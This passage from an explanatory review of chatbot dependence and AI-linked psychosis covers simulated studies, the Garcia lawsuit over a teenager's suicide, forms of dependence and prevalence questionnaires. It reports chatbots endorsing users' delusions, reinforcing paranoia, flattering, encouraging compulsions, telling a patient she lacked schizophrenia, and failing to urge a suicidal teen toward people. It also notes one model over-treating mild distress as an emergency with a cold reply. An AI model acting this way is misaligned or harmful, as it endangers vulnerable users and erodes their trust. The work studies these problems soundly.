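3. The reply is fluent and confident, so she takes it as the opinion of a well-informed outsider. She believes in the plot a little more, and feels that the chatbot understands her.
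4. Her next message is more suspicious. The model bases its reply on the conversation so far, so that reply becomes more suspicious too.
5. She spends less time with people who might have told her that the lunch was arranged by email. With fewer people to correct her, the loop continues.

Dohnány and colleagues say that, at the extreme, the result resembles folie à deux, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. But the loop strengthens both her belief that her colleagues are plotting and her separate belief that the chatbot understands her. If it strengthened only the second, she could become dependent on the chatbot without becoming psychotic.

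The researchers tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot in one of six styles, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is decent evidence that a chatbot adapts to a suspicious user, but weak evidence about people, because the simulated user was also a language model, and such models readily adapt to whatever is in the conversation. The researchers had also instructed some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia. However, two of the researchers report similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at UK clinics.

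It's also unclear how much an emotional bond adds to a chatbot's influence on users' beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of a general knowledge task in which users changed their beliefs more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent. Perceived consciousness was a weaker predictor of belief change. A dependent user may be no easier to mislead than someone who simply thinks the chatbot is clever.

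Nielsen and Osler object to the comparison with folie à deux because the classic version starts with one psychotic person, and a chatbot isn't psychotic. They also think the focus on beliefs misses a deeper change, which they call existential drift. Other people help keep a person's sense of reality steady because they have their own view of the world and sometimes disagree. A chatbot has no view of its own, but it can feel like someone who does. When it keeps agreeing, a user may gradually come to treat a private way of seeing things as ordinary. Some users would feel the growing distance from other people, but others wouldn't notice it because the chatbot's company would make them feel they still shared a world with someone.

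Nielsen and Osler say drift matters little for most users, for whom the chatbot is one voice among many. They worry more about people who are already isolated or unwell. Drift need not involve delusion or illness, and they compare it to what happens in cults and conspiracy groups, except that those contain other people. They think drift may contribute to psychosis in someone already predisposed to it, but admit it is hard to say where severe drift becomes psychosis.

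The idea describes a real state between Colin's condition in September and his condition in January, in which someone might be neither deluded nor thinking quite like everyone else. But Nielsen and Osler call their account of how it happens speculative, and they offer no measurements. Without a way to measure drift, researchers can't tell whether dependent users drift more than others, or whether people who drift are more likely to become psychotic.

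### A simulated decline from dependence to danger

Aquilina and colleagues scripted a similar decline to test how chatbots respond. A language model played 30 invented users, based on features of 40 reported cases, in 16-turn conversations. Ten were emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The others believed that it was conscious or that they had a divine mission.

Every conversation began with small talk. At mild distress, the dependent users ignored a friend's call to keep chatting and worried about losing the chatbot. At moderate distress, they said only the chatbot understood them, and they panicked when someone interrupted. They also withdrew from other people, and their daily lives suffered. In the last four turns, they made remarks that sounded like goodbyes and hinted at harming themselves. Each conversation had a matched version in which the same user went through the same levels of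 distress without the attachment or delusion.

The study classes emotional dependence as a type of delusion, which is questionable. In one of its example messages, someone has cancelled plans again because talking to the chatbot feels safer than being around people. That person may be lonely and need help, but the message contains no obviously false belief. By Nielsen and Osler's standard, it would take much more to show a loss of contact with reality.

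The models responded very differently. When users had one of the three "delusions", Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the belief or let it pass in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models in 53% to 61%. Dependent users generally got better responses than users with a divine mission. This table shows how often the models urged them to seek help in the last, dangerous phase:

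| Model | Dependent users | Users with a divine mission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 47% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 13% | 3% |

The weaker models could identify the distress but failed in how they replied to it. When Aquilina and colleagues had models rate the distress before replying, the models gave the highest available rating to at least 88% of the messages in the last phase, even with the delusions present.

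Part of the explanation may be that chatbots gradually build on the user's premises over several replies, which checks on single replies miss. In a sample of 50 matched pairs of conversations, Aquilina and colleagues counted how many replies in a row had accepted the user's premises. After four or more, the models recommended help in 24% of dangerous turns if the user was deluded, and in 60% if the user was only distressed. However, the sample mixed all six models, and the worst ones may simply have been bad at both challenging beliefs and recommending help.

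A chatbot can also treat dependence too much like an emergency. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended help in 67% of conversations with deluded users at the first sign of mild distress. When one user said he was sleeping badly and their connection was holding him together, the model called this a warning sign and later told him, "I can't be your lifeline." Aquilina and colleagues judged the replies safe but cold. If Owen got such a reply, he might well take it as a rejection and stop mentioning how he felt.

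The experiment says nothing about how often dependent people get worse. Its users reached the dangerous phase because the script sent them there.

### Could they be separate problems?

Treuer and Incze accept that people with emerging psychosis may seek out a chatbot's company, so the software developer's late nights of typing could have been an early symptom of her psychosis rather than a cause of it. Or the strain of a sick child, a job and an unhappy marriage could have produced both the dependence and the psychosis.

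Some crises don't seem to require dependence on a chatbot. The cases Aquilina and colleagues collected include a 41-year-old man who had used AI for long periods at work. He had once had a drug-induced psychosis, and he was taking hormone supplements and barely sleeping. Another case is a woman whose schizophrenia had been under control for years. According to a relative, she stopped her medication after a chatbot told her she didn't have the illness. Girgis thinks cases of stopped medication are probably more common than the ones that reach the news. They can begin with one piece of bad advice, without months of attachment.

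Nielsen and Osler add that if chatbots could cause psychosis from scratch, there should be far more cases, given how many people use them. Girgis puts the number of reported cases in the double digits, among hundreds of millions of users. But that count comes from news stories and lawsuits, which must miss many cases. The argument is also weak evidence against a pathway that affects only a vulnerable minority. Both views could be right about different patients, since dependence could have contributed to the developer's psychosis but only coincided with someone else's.

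### The Garcia case

The best-known account of dependence on a chatbot before a death comes from a lawsuit. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations. The court was deciding whether her claims could go ahead, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true without testing them.

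Garcia alleged that Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023 and was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room and left the school basketball team. In his journal he wrote that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. According to the complaint, as reported in the ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*, he became severely sleep-deprived and deceived his parents to get round their screen limits. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character, and died.

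Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human, and the platform had no way to alert an adult. A check on a single exchange could have caught this alleged failure, but it would have been much less likely to catch his months of withdrawal, which his parents saw without knowing the cause. The last messages in the ruling are about coming "home" to the character, and a simple filter might have missed them. But Garcia says that he wrote other things in his final minutes, which the company kept confidential as trade secrets, so the public can't judge what a filter would have found.

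The case never reached a trial on these questions. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), and Legal Newsline found that they had released few details. Even if every allegation is true, one case can't show whether Sewell would have lived without the app, whether an emerging illness caused both his attachment and his death, or how many teenagers become just as attached and never reach a crisis.

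No study has followed dependent users long enough to measure how many reach a crisis. The scoping review, published in August 2026, found 36 articles on AI dependence. Only one was longitudinal, and it surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice about anxiety and depression, not psychosis or suicidal crises. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis, six were conceptual and one tested chatbots with simulated users. Answering the question would require a large study that followed both dependent users and similar people who aren't dependent. If one dependent user in 500 reached a crisis each year, researchers who followed a thousand for a year would expect to see only two crises.

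## What forms does it take?

People who can't stop using a chatbot want different things from it, and their use harms them in different ways. Owen talks to an invented character at midnight because he feels low. Someone else may be writing the four-hundredth episode of a romance, asking again whether a headache is a tumour, or struggling to write a two-line email without the chatbot's help.

Shen and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to sort such users, in a paper presented in 2026 at CHI, a research conference on how people use computers. They searched for Reddit forums using keywords such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and collected 794 posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. Three coders kept the 334 in which people described their own trouble with a chatbot, and recorded what had drawn each person in, what symptoms they mentioned and what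 else was going on in their lives. When the coders worked separately on the same sample, their agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Shen and colleagues identified three types from this reading. They classed 125 entries as escapist roleplay, 86 as pseudosocial companionship and 13 as epistemic rabbit holes (endless questioning). They couldn't classify the other 110. When an entry fitted two types, the coders agreed on the main one.

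Symptoms appeared in 197 entries. In 55% of these, the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts, in 32% it got in the way of other activities, and in about 23% the person described failing to cut down. These percentages depend on what people chose to post, and some may have tried and failed to stop without mentioning it. The counts also don't show which type is most common among chatbot users in general, since many of the people quoted used Character.AI, which suits roleplay.

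### Escapist roleplay

In escapist roleplay, the user invents a world and a character to play in it, and the chatbot plays everyone else. The roleplay offers a life more exciting than the user's own, or easier to control. One user described a fantasy world where "everything was under my control and no problems existed." The researchers paraphrased all their quotations to protect people's privacy. Other users wanted to spend time with a television character or a celebrity they already adored.

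Unlike a novel, a roleplay can always have another chapter, and a user who gets bored can start again with a different version of the same character. One person kept thinking about how to continue the many stories they had begun.

They mostly lose time and their interest in everything else. "I found no real interest in anything beyond using the bots," one wrote. Another spent whole days on prompts and stories and neglected schoolwork. Of the roleplay entries that mentioned symptoms, 66% described this preoccupation, compared with 47% of the companionship entries.

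In 22 entries, users mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so absorbing that it interferes with daily life. One user had struggled with it for a long time before Character.AI made it "far more intense." Plenty of people write fan fiction or play fantasy games for hours and are fine, so an elaborate imaginary world is not in itself a sign of trouble.

Another 23 entries described compulsive sexual use. Shen and colleagues don't count this as a fourth type because they see sex as one use of a chatbot rather than a distinct way of relating to it. Sessions can be short. One user reinstalled an app in a doctor's waiting room, spent 25 minutes in a sexual scene, felt guilty and sick, and deleted it again.

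### Pseudosocial companionship

People in this group treat the chatbot as a friend, relative or partner, and want affection and attention from it. Loneliness came up in 23 entries. One user had moved away and gone for years with hardly any kindness from other people. "With the chatbot though, I felt loved and cared for," they wrote.

People who have partners can also turn to a chatbot for acceptance. In Ynetnews' *Is AI making your crisis worse?* (2026), the clinical psychologist Liora Goichman-Magril describes a man who feels criticised and unappreciated in his relationship. At his lowest moments he turns to a chatbot that he has set up to answer as a woman. It accepts him exactly as he is and never complains, which makes it hard for his partner to compete.

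Users return to chatbots partly because the relationship carries little risk. In the forums Shen and colleagues studied, a few users said they were relieved that the chatbot couldn't be hurt, so they could never disappoint it or say the wrong thing. Five used it as a free therapist. One said a "comfort bot" had helped them work through trauma and seek medical help. This benefit came from the same bond that the researchers classed as addictive.

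Using a chatbot for companionship can harm other relationships, and the comfort sometimes doesn't last. One user knew the companion wasn't real and cried over the hours spent on something imaginary, but carried on because it felt good, until "eventually I was just left feeling lonely again." Difficulty managing emotions appeared in 36% of the companionship entries with symptoms and 17% of the roleplay ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that users become distressed when they compare easy intimacy with a chatbot to their harder relationships offline. People who already find their emotions hard to manage may also be more likely to look for a companion.

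Companionship overlaps with roleplay, and the coders found the two hard to separate. Roleplayers often want variety, though, while someone with a companion wants the same one every night. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) describes a Reddit user who had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot and thought that sticking to one had deepened the attachment.

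### Epistemic rabbit holes

In this form, users are drawn to information. The user asks a question, gets an answer in seconds, thinks of another question and is still asking when they should be at work. This habit can be hard to recognise as a problem because it looks like learning, and some users told themselves they were being "productive".

Users report losing time and concentration. One noticed brain fog and a headache after a long session, and worried because years of gaming and browsing had never done that. Another said the thought of going back to Google made them anxious because blog posts take so long to get to the point.

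The evidence for this type is limited. Only nine of the 13 entries mentioned any symptoms. Six described conflict with other activities and three described changes in thinking. None was coded as a relapse, but this is weak evidence that people find this habit easier to quit. If the true rate were 23%, as in the other two types, nine entries would include no relapses about one time in ten by chance. One quoted user also described trying to stop and being held back by the urge to look something up.

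### Reassurance seeking

Someone seeking reassurance asks the same question repeatedly, unlike a person in a rabbit hole, who keeps asking new ones. Shen and colleagues don't treat reassurance seeking as a separate type, but it is familiar from anxiety disorders and from obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to do things that relieve them.

Suppose a man feels a twinge in his chest and asks a chatbot whether he is having a heart attack. It says that a strained muscle is more likely and lists the warning signs. He feels better for ten minutes. Then he wonders whether he should have mentioned that his arm aches, so he asks again.

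He keeps asking because it brings relief. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, meaning that a behaviour becomes more likely because it ends something unpleasant. Each time he asks, his fear drops, so he learns that asking works. He never waits long enough to learn that the fear would have faded anyway. *The comfort paradox in emotional AI* adds that as relief gets easier to obtain, people may seek it when they are less anxious. Part of its evidence is research linking frequent use of calming apps to higher anxiety, which is weak support because anxious people have more reason to use these apps.

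The standard psychological treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, tries to break this loop. The patient faces something they fear without performing the ritual that would relieve the fear. A woman afraid of contamination might touch a door handle and not wash her hands. She learns from the surprise when the disaster she expects doesn't happen. If she asks a chatbot whether she could have caught something, she may get the certainty she wants before she has had time to learn.

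Someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder may ask a chatbot for reassurance instead of a relative. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, point out that a relative hesitates, gets tired of the question, and can agree with the therapist to stop answering it. A chatbot replies at once and addresses the user's exact fear, and the user can ask it to rephrase until the answer fits the doubt. Zaboski and colleagues think a person who answered instantly, with certainty and without limit would do the same damage.

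When relatives join in a patient's rituals, symptoms often get worse and treatment works less well. Chatbots could plausibly have the same effect, but Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has yet tested whether a chatbot's reassurance interferes with what patients learn in treatment. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* also finds no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria, in which searching for health information makes a person more anxious and leads to more searching.

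People with OCD have described the loop in forum posts. *Reassurance Robots* (2026), a study of these posts, quotes one person who wrote that Google also gives reassurance but doesn't get into the specifics as ChatGPT does, and added, "It's so hard to stop." Some posters warned others not to start. One said that ChatGPT had eventually refused to answer any more reassurance questions, while another said that it had encouraged their compulsions.

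*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a first-person account of three years of using ChatGPT during panic attacks, describes an episode in which the chatbot both reassured the writer and discouraged repeated checking. The writer was dizzy, had a blood pressure reading of 150/90 and was afraid of dying. ChatGPT first explained that the reading alone wasn't an emergency. When the writer measured again, it advised against checking just to watch the reading fall. The writer then reported that it was "finally" 125/79, and ChatGPT pointed to that word as a sign that the writer now needed a normal reading to feel allowed to calm down. By then the writer had taken more than 30 readings in half an hour. The advice was good, but one episode can't show how often chatbots give it or whether people follow it.

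It is normal to ask a chatbot for comfort, even twice. Goichman-Magril suggests watching for repeated versions of "Are you sure I have nothing to worry about?" when each answer calms the person for only a few minutes.

### Cognitive over-reliance

Someone who keeps checking their judgement with a chatbot may stop trusting their own judgement. In *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, Armstrong (2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s under the name Hailey. Hailey had an anxiety disorder and depression, both fairly well controlled, and had always managed her work, studies and friendships. In the summer of 2024, her boss suggested that staff use ChatGPT to write emails to customers.

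Over the next two years she came to use the chatbot for about 90% of her professional emails, asking "How about now?" after each revision. She uploaded texts from a man she was dating and asked whether he was losing interest. She had it predict whether graduate schools would accept her, although the predictions made her more distressed. She knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told it not to sugarcoat its answers. She then sensibly asked, "Are you just saying that?", but she was asking the same chatbot she had begun to doubt.

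At university she could come home from a night out and write an essay in a few hours. "Now [when faced with a writing task], I just stare at the screen," she told her therapist. Asked whether she had lost competence or confidence, she said confidence. The rest of her account supports this, since she still chose presents and planned birthdays without help, and could go for days without opening ChatGPT when life was settled. That looks more like a habit triggered by uncertainty than a general loss of ability. But nobody tested her writing before or after, and Armstrong acknowledges that there was no clear way to tell a real decline from a perceived one.

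Other people let chatbots think for them mainly to save effort. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the others typically used one several times a week. Session length didn't clearly differ between the two groups.

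The participants' accounts show a difference between using a chatbot to save time and letting it do the thinking. Having a chatbot put together a skincare routine saves an evening of reading, but one participant felt unable to make a decision without talking to a chatbot first. Another had "completely depended on AI" to pass a maths class. Some said their grades had improved, which gave them a good reason to continue, though one of them admitted to learning less.

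A programmer in the study now spent more time reviewing code than writing it and had noticed their coding skills starting to fade. They felt pressure to work faster and said that spending hours on a problem unaided brought little return. Because the programmer's surroundings reward this way of working, it's hard to call it a purely personal failing.

Losing confidence can then lead people to use chatbots more. Hailey first had ChatGPT summarise a chapter because she was "feeling lazy", and later felt less able to read long texts by herself. One of the young adults knew, logically, that they could learn without a chatbot but still found new problems much more intimidating without one. If each task handed to a chatbot makes working alone more unpleasant, the chatbot becomes more attractive even if it doesn't improve.

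These accounts are strong evidence of how people feel, but much weaker evidence of what they can still do. Some came from people who thought a friend or relative was dependent. Participants may also have used "dependent" to mean something mild. Those who described themselves as dependent typically answered "I rely too much on AI chatbots" with a 2 on a four-point scale, which is on the side of disagreement. The researchers conclude that existing questionnaires miss what dependence on AI is like. They may be right, but some participants could have meant only that they used a chatbot a lot and would miss it, as someone might say they depend on their car.

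### Do these forms share a mechanism or only a label?

Research on the subject has split along similar lines. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies found in a July 2025 search and sorted them into three strands. Because researchers often defined one thing and measured another, the team sorted the studies again by the content of their questions. Different traits and circumstances tended to go with higher scores in each strand.

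| Strand | What it covers | Main correlates |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | Loss of control, usually measured with questions about addiction | Depression, loneliness, social anxiety, low self-esteem and escapism; being younger and male |
| Cognitive over-reliance | Handing over tasks and judgement | Academic stress, frustrated psychological needs, trust in AI and knowledge of it |
| Emotional dependence | A bond with the chatbot | Loneliness, fear of abandonment in relationships, and seeing the chatbot as warm or emotionally intelligent |

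The three problems in the table may be less separate than they look, because researchers can only find the correlates they look for. Studies of over-reliance come almost entirely from schools and universities, so researchers asked about academic stress. Researchers studying Replika users had less reason to ask about it. Across the whole review, 20 of the 37 studies used university students and 17 came from China. Loneliness appears in two of the three rows, and it might have appeared in the over-reliance row too if more of those studies had measured it.

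The questionnaires make the strands even harder to separate. One study used a single measure that included "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT," "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend," and a preference for using ChatGPT to find information. Ruth, the payroll programmer, would agree only with the preference. Another study borrowed seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction. Eight studies examined emotional dependence, but only three measured it as an emotional bond.

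Even over-reliance may take more than one form. Two studies found that students with more confidence in their academic ability relied on AI more, the opposite of Hailey's pattern. One of them confused self-confidence with belief in the AI's effectiveness, but the other didn't. Perhaps anxious people delegate because they doubt their own work, while confident people delegate because they assume they could do it themselves if they had to.

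Zhu and colleagues show how a broad label can hide such differences. They had language models sort posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. The largest group, at 38.57%, was "self-regulation difficulties". It included attachment to a companion, relapses, tips for cutting down, and people embarrassed at work by mistakes in chatbot-written text. The theme of addiction, dependency and displaced relationships made up only about 15%. These percentages are based on 1,185 posts, about half of the 2,428 collected, and they reflect the choice of forums more than they reflect chatbot users.

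These forms may still share a common mechanism. Shen and colleagues propose one they call the "AI Genie", in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. Dagnino and colleagues similarly suggest that because a chatbot is always available and doesn't judge, it is both a comfortable companion and an easy place to offload work. They suspect that some people who start with practical tasks drift into emotional reliance without noticing.

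Some users seem to drift from one use to another. Hailey went from customer emails to texts from boyfriends. A poster in *Reassurance Robots* began with homework and was soon asking what to wear and what to eat. Shen and colleagues noticed that people's use tended to broaden in this way over time more than it lengthened.

A chatbot's availability explains why one product can serve all these purposes, but healthy users enjoy it too, so it doesn't explain why a particular person gets stuck. Relief from something unpleasant is a better candidate. It fits reassurance seeking very well, and a lonely person's companion or an unhappy person's fantasy world fairly well. It fits the rabbit hole less well, since the pleasure of a new answer may be enough to keep someone there. Relief is also too general to be a reason for grouping conditions together, since it also explains why people take painkillers.

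Dagnino and colleagues leave open whether the cognitive and emotional forms are separate, are two signs of one process, or reinforce each other. To find out, researchers would have to measure all the forms in the same people for months and see whether they rise and fall together. They could also change how the chatbot responds. If it gave less certain answers to a repeated worry, the cycle of seeking reassurance should weaken, but someone hundreds of episodes into a romance would probably keep writing.

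## How common is it?

Nobody has a good estimate of how many people use chatbots in an unhealthy way. Published figures range from a fraction of one percent to well over half, mostly because researchers have counted different things in different groups.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Vasiliu cites studies that classed 17% to 24% of a group of Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI, and 32.7% of a group of Zimbabwean students as addicted to it. Nguyen and colleagues analysed donated companion conversations and found behaviour relevant to overreliance in 63.2% of them and visible harm in 10.5%.

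OpenAI looked for signs of unhealthy use in what people typed during one week, whereas the adolescents and students filled in questionnaires about themselves. The companion figures are percentages of conversations from people who already used a companion app and agreed to hand over their chats. A questionnaire could easily identify Owen, the student who keeps failing to give up his midnight hour of chatting. OpenAI's method probably wouldn't, even if his character ran on ChatGPT, because he never tells the character that he can't stop.

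Even within one company's data, the rate depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users but only 0.03% of messages show heightened attachment, since even very attached users also send messages about everyday topics.

### The questionnaires

Most published percentages for dependence or addiction come from questionnaires. People rate how much they agree with each statement, and researchers add up or average the ratings. Vasiliu found at least seven such questionnaires, and more have appeared since. Dagnino and colleagues observe that studies have multiplied without a common framework.

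Several of these questionnaires were adapted from ones on other subjects. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* took ten statements about smartphone addiction, replaced the smartphone with generative AI, and altered several to suit Chinese school students. Another scale derives from one for addiction to WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. A typical statement, from a six-item scale in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, is "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success" (GAI is generative AI). People answer from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often).

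The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu and colleagues published in 2024, has 11 statements based on the American diagnostic manual's criteria for addiction. They cover preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, loss of control, conflict and using ChatGPT to change one's mood. In the original sample of 1,040 Taiwanese adults, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others and gave similar answers when they took the test again.

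A given score is hard to interpret because descriptions of the scoring conflict. Vasiliu's review lists four possible answers to each of the eleven statements, worth 1 to 4 points, but gives a range of totals from 11 to 55. With four answers the highest possible total is 44, and a total of 55 would require a fifth answer worth 5 points. *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (Tiring and İslamoğlu, 2026) is also inconsistent, describing a five-point format in the abstract and answers from 1 to 4 in the methods. A total of 40 would be close to the maximum on the four-answer version but only about two-thirds of the way up the range on the five-answer one, so comparing two studies that used this scale requires knowing how many answers each offered.

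The Turkish study's evidence on whether the scale works is also mixed. Tiring and İslamoğlu recruited 301 adults through social media and university networks. Nearly three-quarters were 28 or younger, and about 80% reported using ChatGPT for an hour or less. Their average answers add up to about 17, and the lowest possible total is 11, so most of them disagreed with most of the statements.

Their answers were very consistent, with a reliability of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when Tiring and İslamoğlu tested whether one underlying trait could explain the pattern of answers, the fit was poor. The scale scored 0.82 on a common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90, and the first two statements were only weakly related to the rest. The test used the same 301 people whose answers had first suggested a single trait, which should have made it easier to pass. Tiring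 and İslamoğlu call the fit weak to moderate but still conclude that the scale is valid.

People who scored high on this scale also tended to score high on another questionnaire about dependence on AI, with a correlation of 0.52 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). This is some evidence that the two measure related things, but not that either measures harm.

### A scale that separates tasks from company

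The Large Language Model Dependency Scale (LLM-D12) is meant to distinguish people like Ruth from people like Owen. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* that older scales can give two such people similar scores because they combine both kinds of use in a single total.

The LLM-D12 has two sets of six statements and a separate score for each. Here are three from each set:

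| Instrumental dependency | Relationship dependency |
|---|---|
| "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" | "I share details about my private life with it" |
| "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" | "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" |
| "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" | "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others" |

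People answer on a scale from 1, strongly disagree, to 6, strongly agree, with no neutral option. Totals for each set range from 6 to 36, and one statement, about using the chatbot solely as a tool, is scored in reverse. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) matches each statement to the idea behind it. The last statement in the table, for example, is meant to measure whether the chatbot has replaced other people. But it combines two claims, and a person might feel less alone and still want to talk to friends.

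Tran and colleagues tested the Spanish version on 386 people living in Spain. A model with two separate traits fitted the answers much better than a model with one, and earlier work with English and Arabic speakers had found the same two. The fit was only fair, because one index of error was higher than researchers prefer. This is still decent evidence that relying on a chatbot for decisions and treating it as company are separate traits, though people who do one are somewhat more likely to do the other.

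The participants' scores are weak evidence about the Spanish public, because Tran and colleagues accepted only people who used a chatbot almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. They excluded the 15% of respondents who did neither. Even among the remaining participants, companionship was unusual. Their average agreement with the statement that the chatbot helps when they need someone to talk to was 1.9 out of 6. They agreed most, at 3.1, with the statement about feeling more rewarded when completing tasks with it.

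None of the twelve statements is about failed attempts to stop, lost sleep or missed work. The closest are one about losing track of time and the one about needing other people less. Owen might get a middling score for relationship dependency, but it would not reflect the main problem with his use. Tran and colleagues accept that someone can be dependent by this scale's definition without anything being wrong, so a high score is only a reason to ask more questions.

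*Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026) goes further. Its five-item scale covers only emotional dependence, leaving out task use and time spent, which would spare Ruth a misleading score. In a test on 5,855 people, the scale worked the same way for both sexes and across stages of schooling. The paper proposes using it for screening, but that would require a rule about which scores should cause concern.

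### Why a score is not a case

Doctors have such rules for depression. The PHQ-2, a two-question screen, gives a score from 0 to 6, and the usual threshold is 3. That threshold correctly identifies about 83% of people with major depression and correctly rules it out for about 92% of people without it. Researchers could calculate those figures because they could compare the scores with diagnoses.

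Researchers can't yet set a cut-off score for chatbot dependence. No diagnostic manual includes it, so there is no agreed group of people who have it against which to test a score. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) reports that its eight-item scale has no clinical cut-off. It treats scores as higher or lower and doesn't count cases.

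A researcher can still pick a threshold, but the result then depends largely on that choice. The averages and reliability that Tran and colleagues report for instrumental dependency imply a mean total of about 16 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of about 6.5. If the totals followed a bell curve, a threshold just above 21, the midpoint of the scale, would class about a fifth of the participants as dependent. Raising it by three points would roughly halve that share without any change in the participants' lives.

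An average above the midpoint of a questionnaire does not necessarily mean that unhealthy use is common. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, wrote a 20-item questionnaire for Chinese college students and concluded that dependence among them was relatively high. In one of their samples, 687 students averaged 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 6, a little above the midpoint of 3.5. The students averaged 4.3 on the part called "uncontrollability", but that part covers frequent and growing use as well as trouble controlling it, so a student who just finds a chatbot handy for coursework would score high on it. Their lowest average, 3.4, was for negative impact, the part closest to harm.

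The percentages in Vasiliu's review have the same weakness. The 17% and 24% come from two surveys of the same group of Chinese adolescents, about 13 years old on average, taken a semester apart. The questionnaire had five statements adapted from symptoms of smartphone addiction. The seven-point rise could mean that dependence was spreading quickly, or that more pupils had begun to use AI for homework and so agreed with more of the statements. Vasiliu says the evidence across the field lacks clinical correlates, meaning that researchers haven't tied it to what a doctor would find.

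The Zimbabwean study surveyed 248 undergraduates, who averaged about 18 interactions with AI a day. It did measure loss of control, and 65.8% reported failed attempts to cut down, but the review doesn't make clear whether that figure covers all the students or only those classed as addicted. The researchers also linked bingeing to unreliable internet access. A student who can only get online on Tuesdays and uses a chatbot all day might look addicted on a questionnaire, even though they would spread the same work over the week if they had a better connection.

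### OpenAI's estimates for a single week

OpenAI had an advantage over all these researchers, because it could look at what its users actually typed. It published three estimates on October 27, 2025. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, so the percentages convert to large numbers:

| Possible signs in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million |
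|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

One person can show signs of both attachment and self-harm, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The first two rows are equal by coincidence.

The 1.2 million is not a count of people whose chatbot use is unhealthy. It excludes harm that users never mention and people who depend on a chatbot without being fond of it. Hailey, who could hardly write an email without ChatGPT, would not belong in any of the three rows.

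OpenAI's weekly estimates also don't show how long attachment lasts, though a brief infatuation and a year of dependence are very different problems. If every attached user stayed attached all year, the yearly total would be about the same as the weekly one. If a typical spell lasted four weeks and nobody had a second, the yearly total would be thirteen times as high.

OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed. It added that for something this rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result.

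### How often would a flag be right?

The example below shows the arithmetic behind that warning. Its figures are hypothetical because OpenAI did not publish its detector's accuracy.

Suppose that 0.15% of users are unhealthily attached, and that a program checks a million users. It flags 95% of the attached users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). The second column shows the same program with a specificity of 99%.

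| Out of a million users | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Really attached | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Attached and flagged | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| Not attached but flagged | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 59% | about 12% |

Even a tiny error rate among unattached users produces many false alarms, because there are 665 of them for every attached user. So although both versions sound impressive, seven of every eight people flagged by the less specific one would be unattached. A company that sent everyone flagged a message expressing concern about their dependence would mostly bother people like Ruth.

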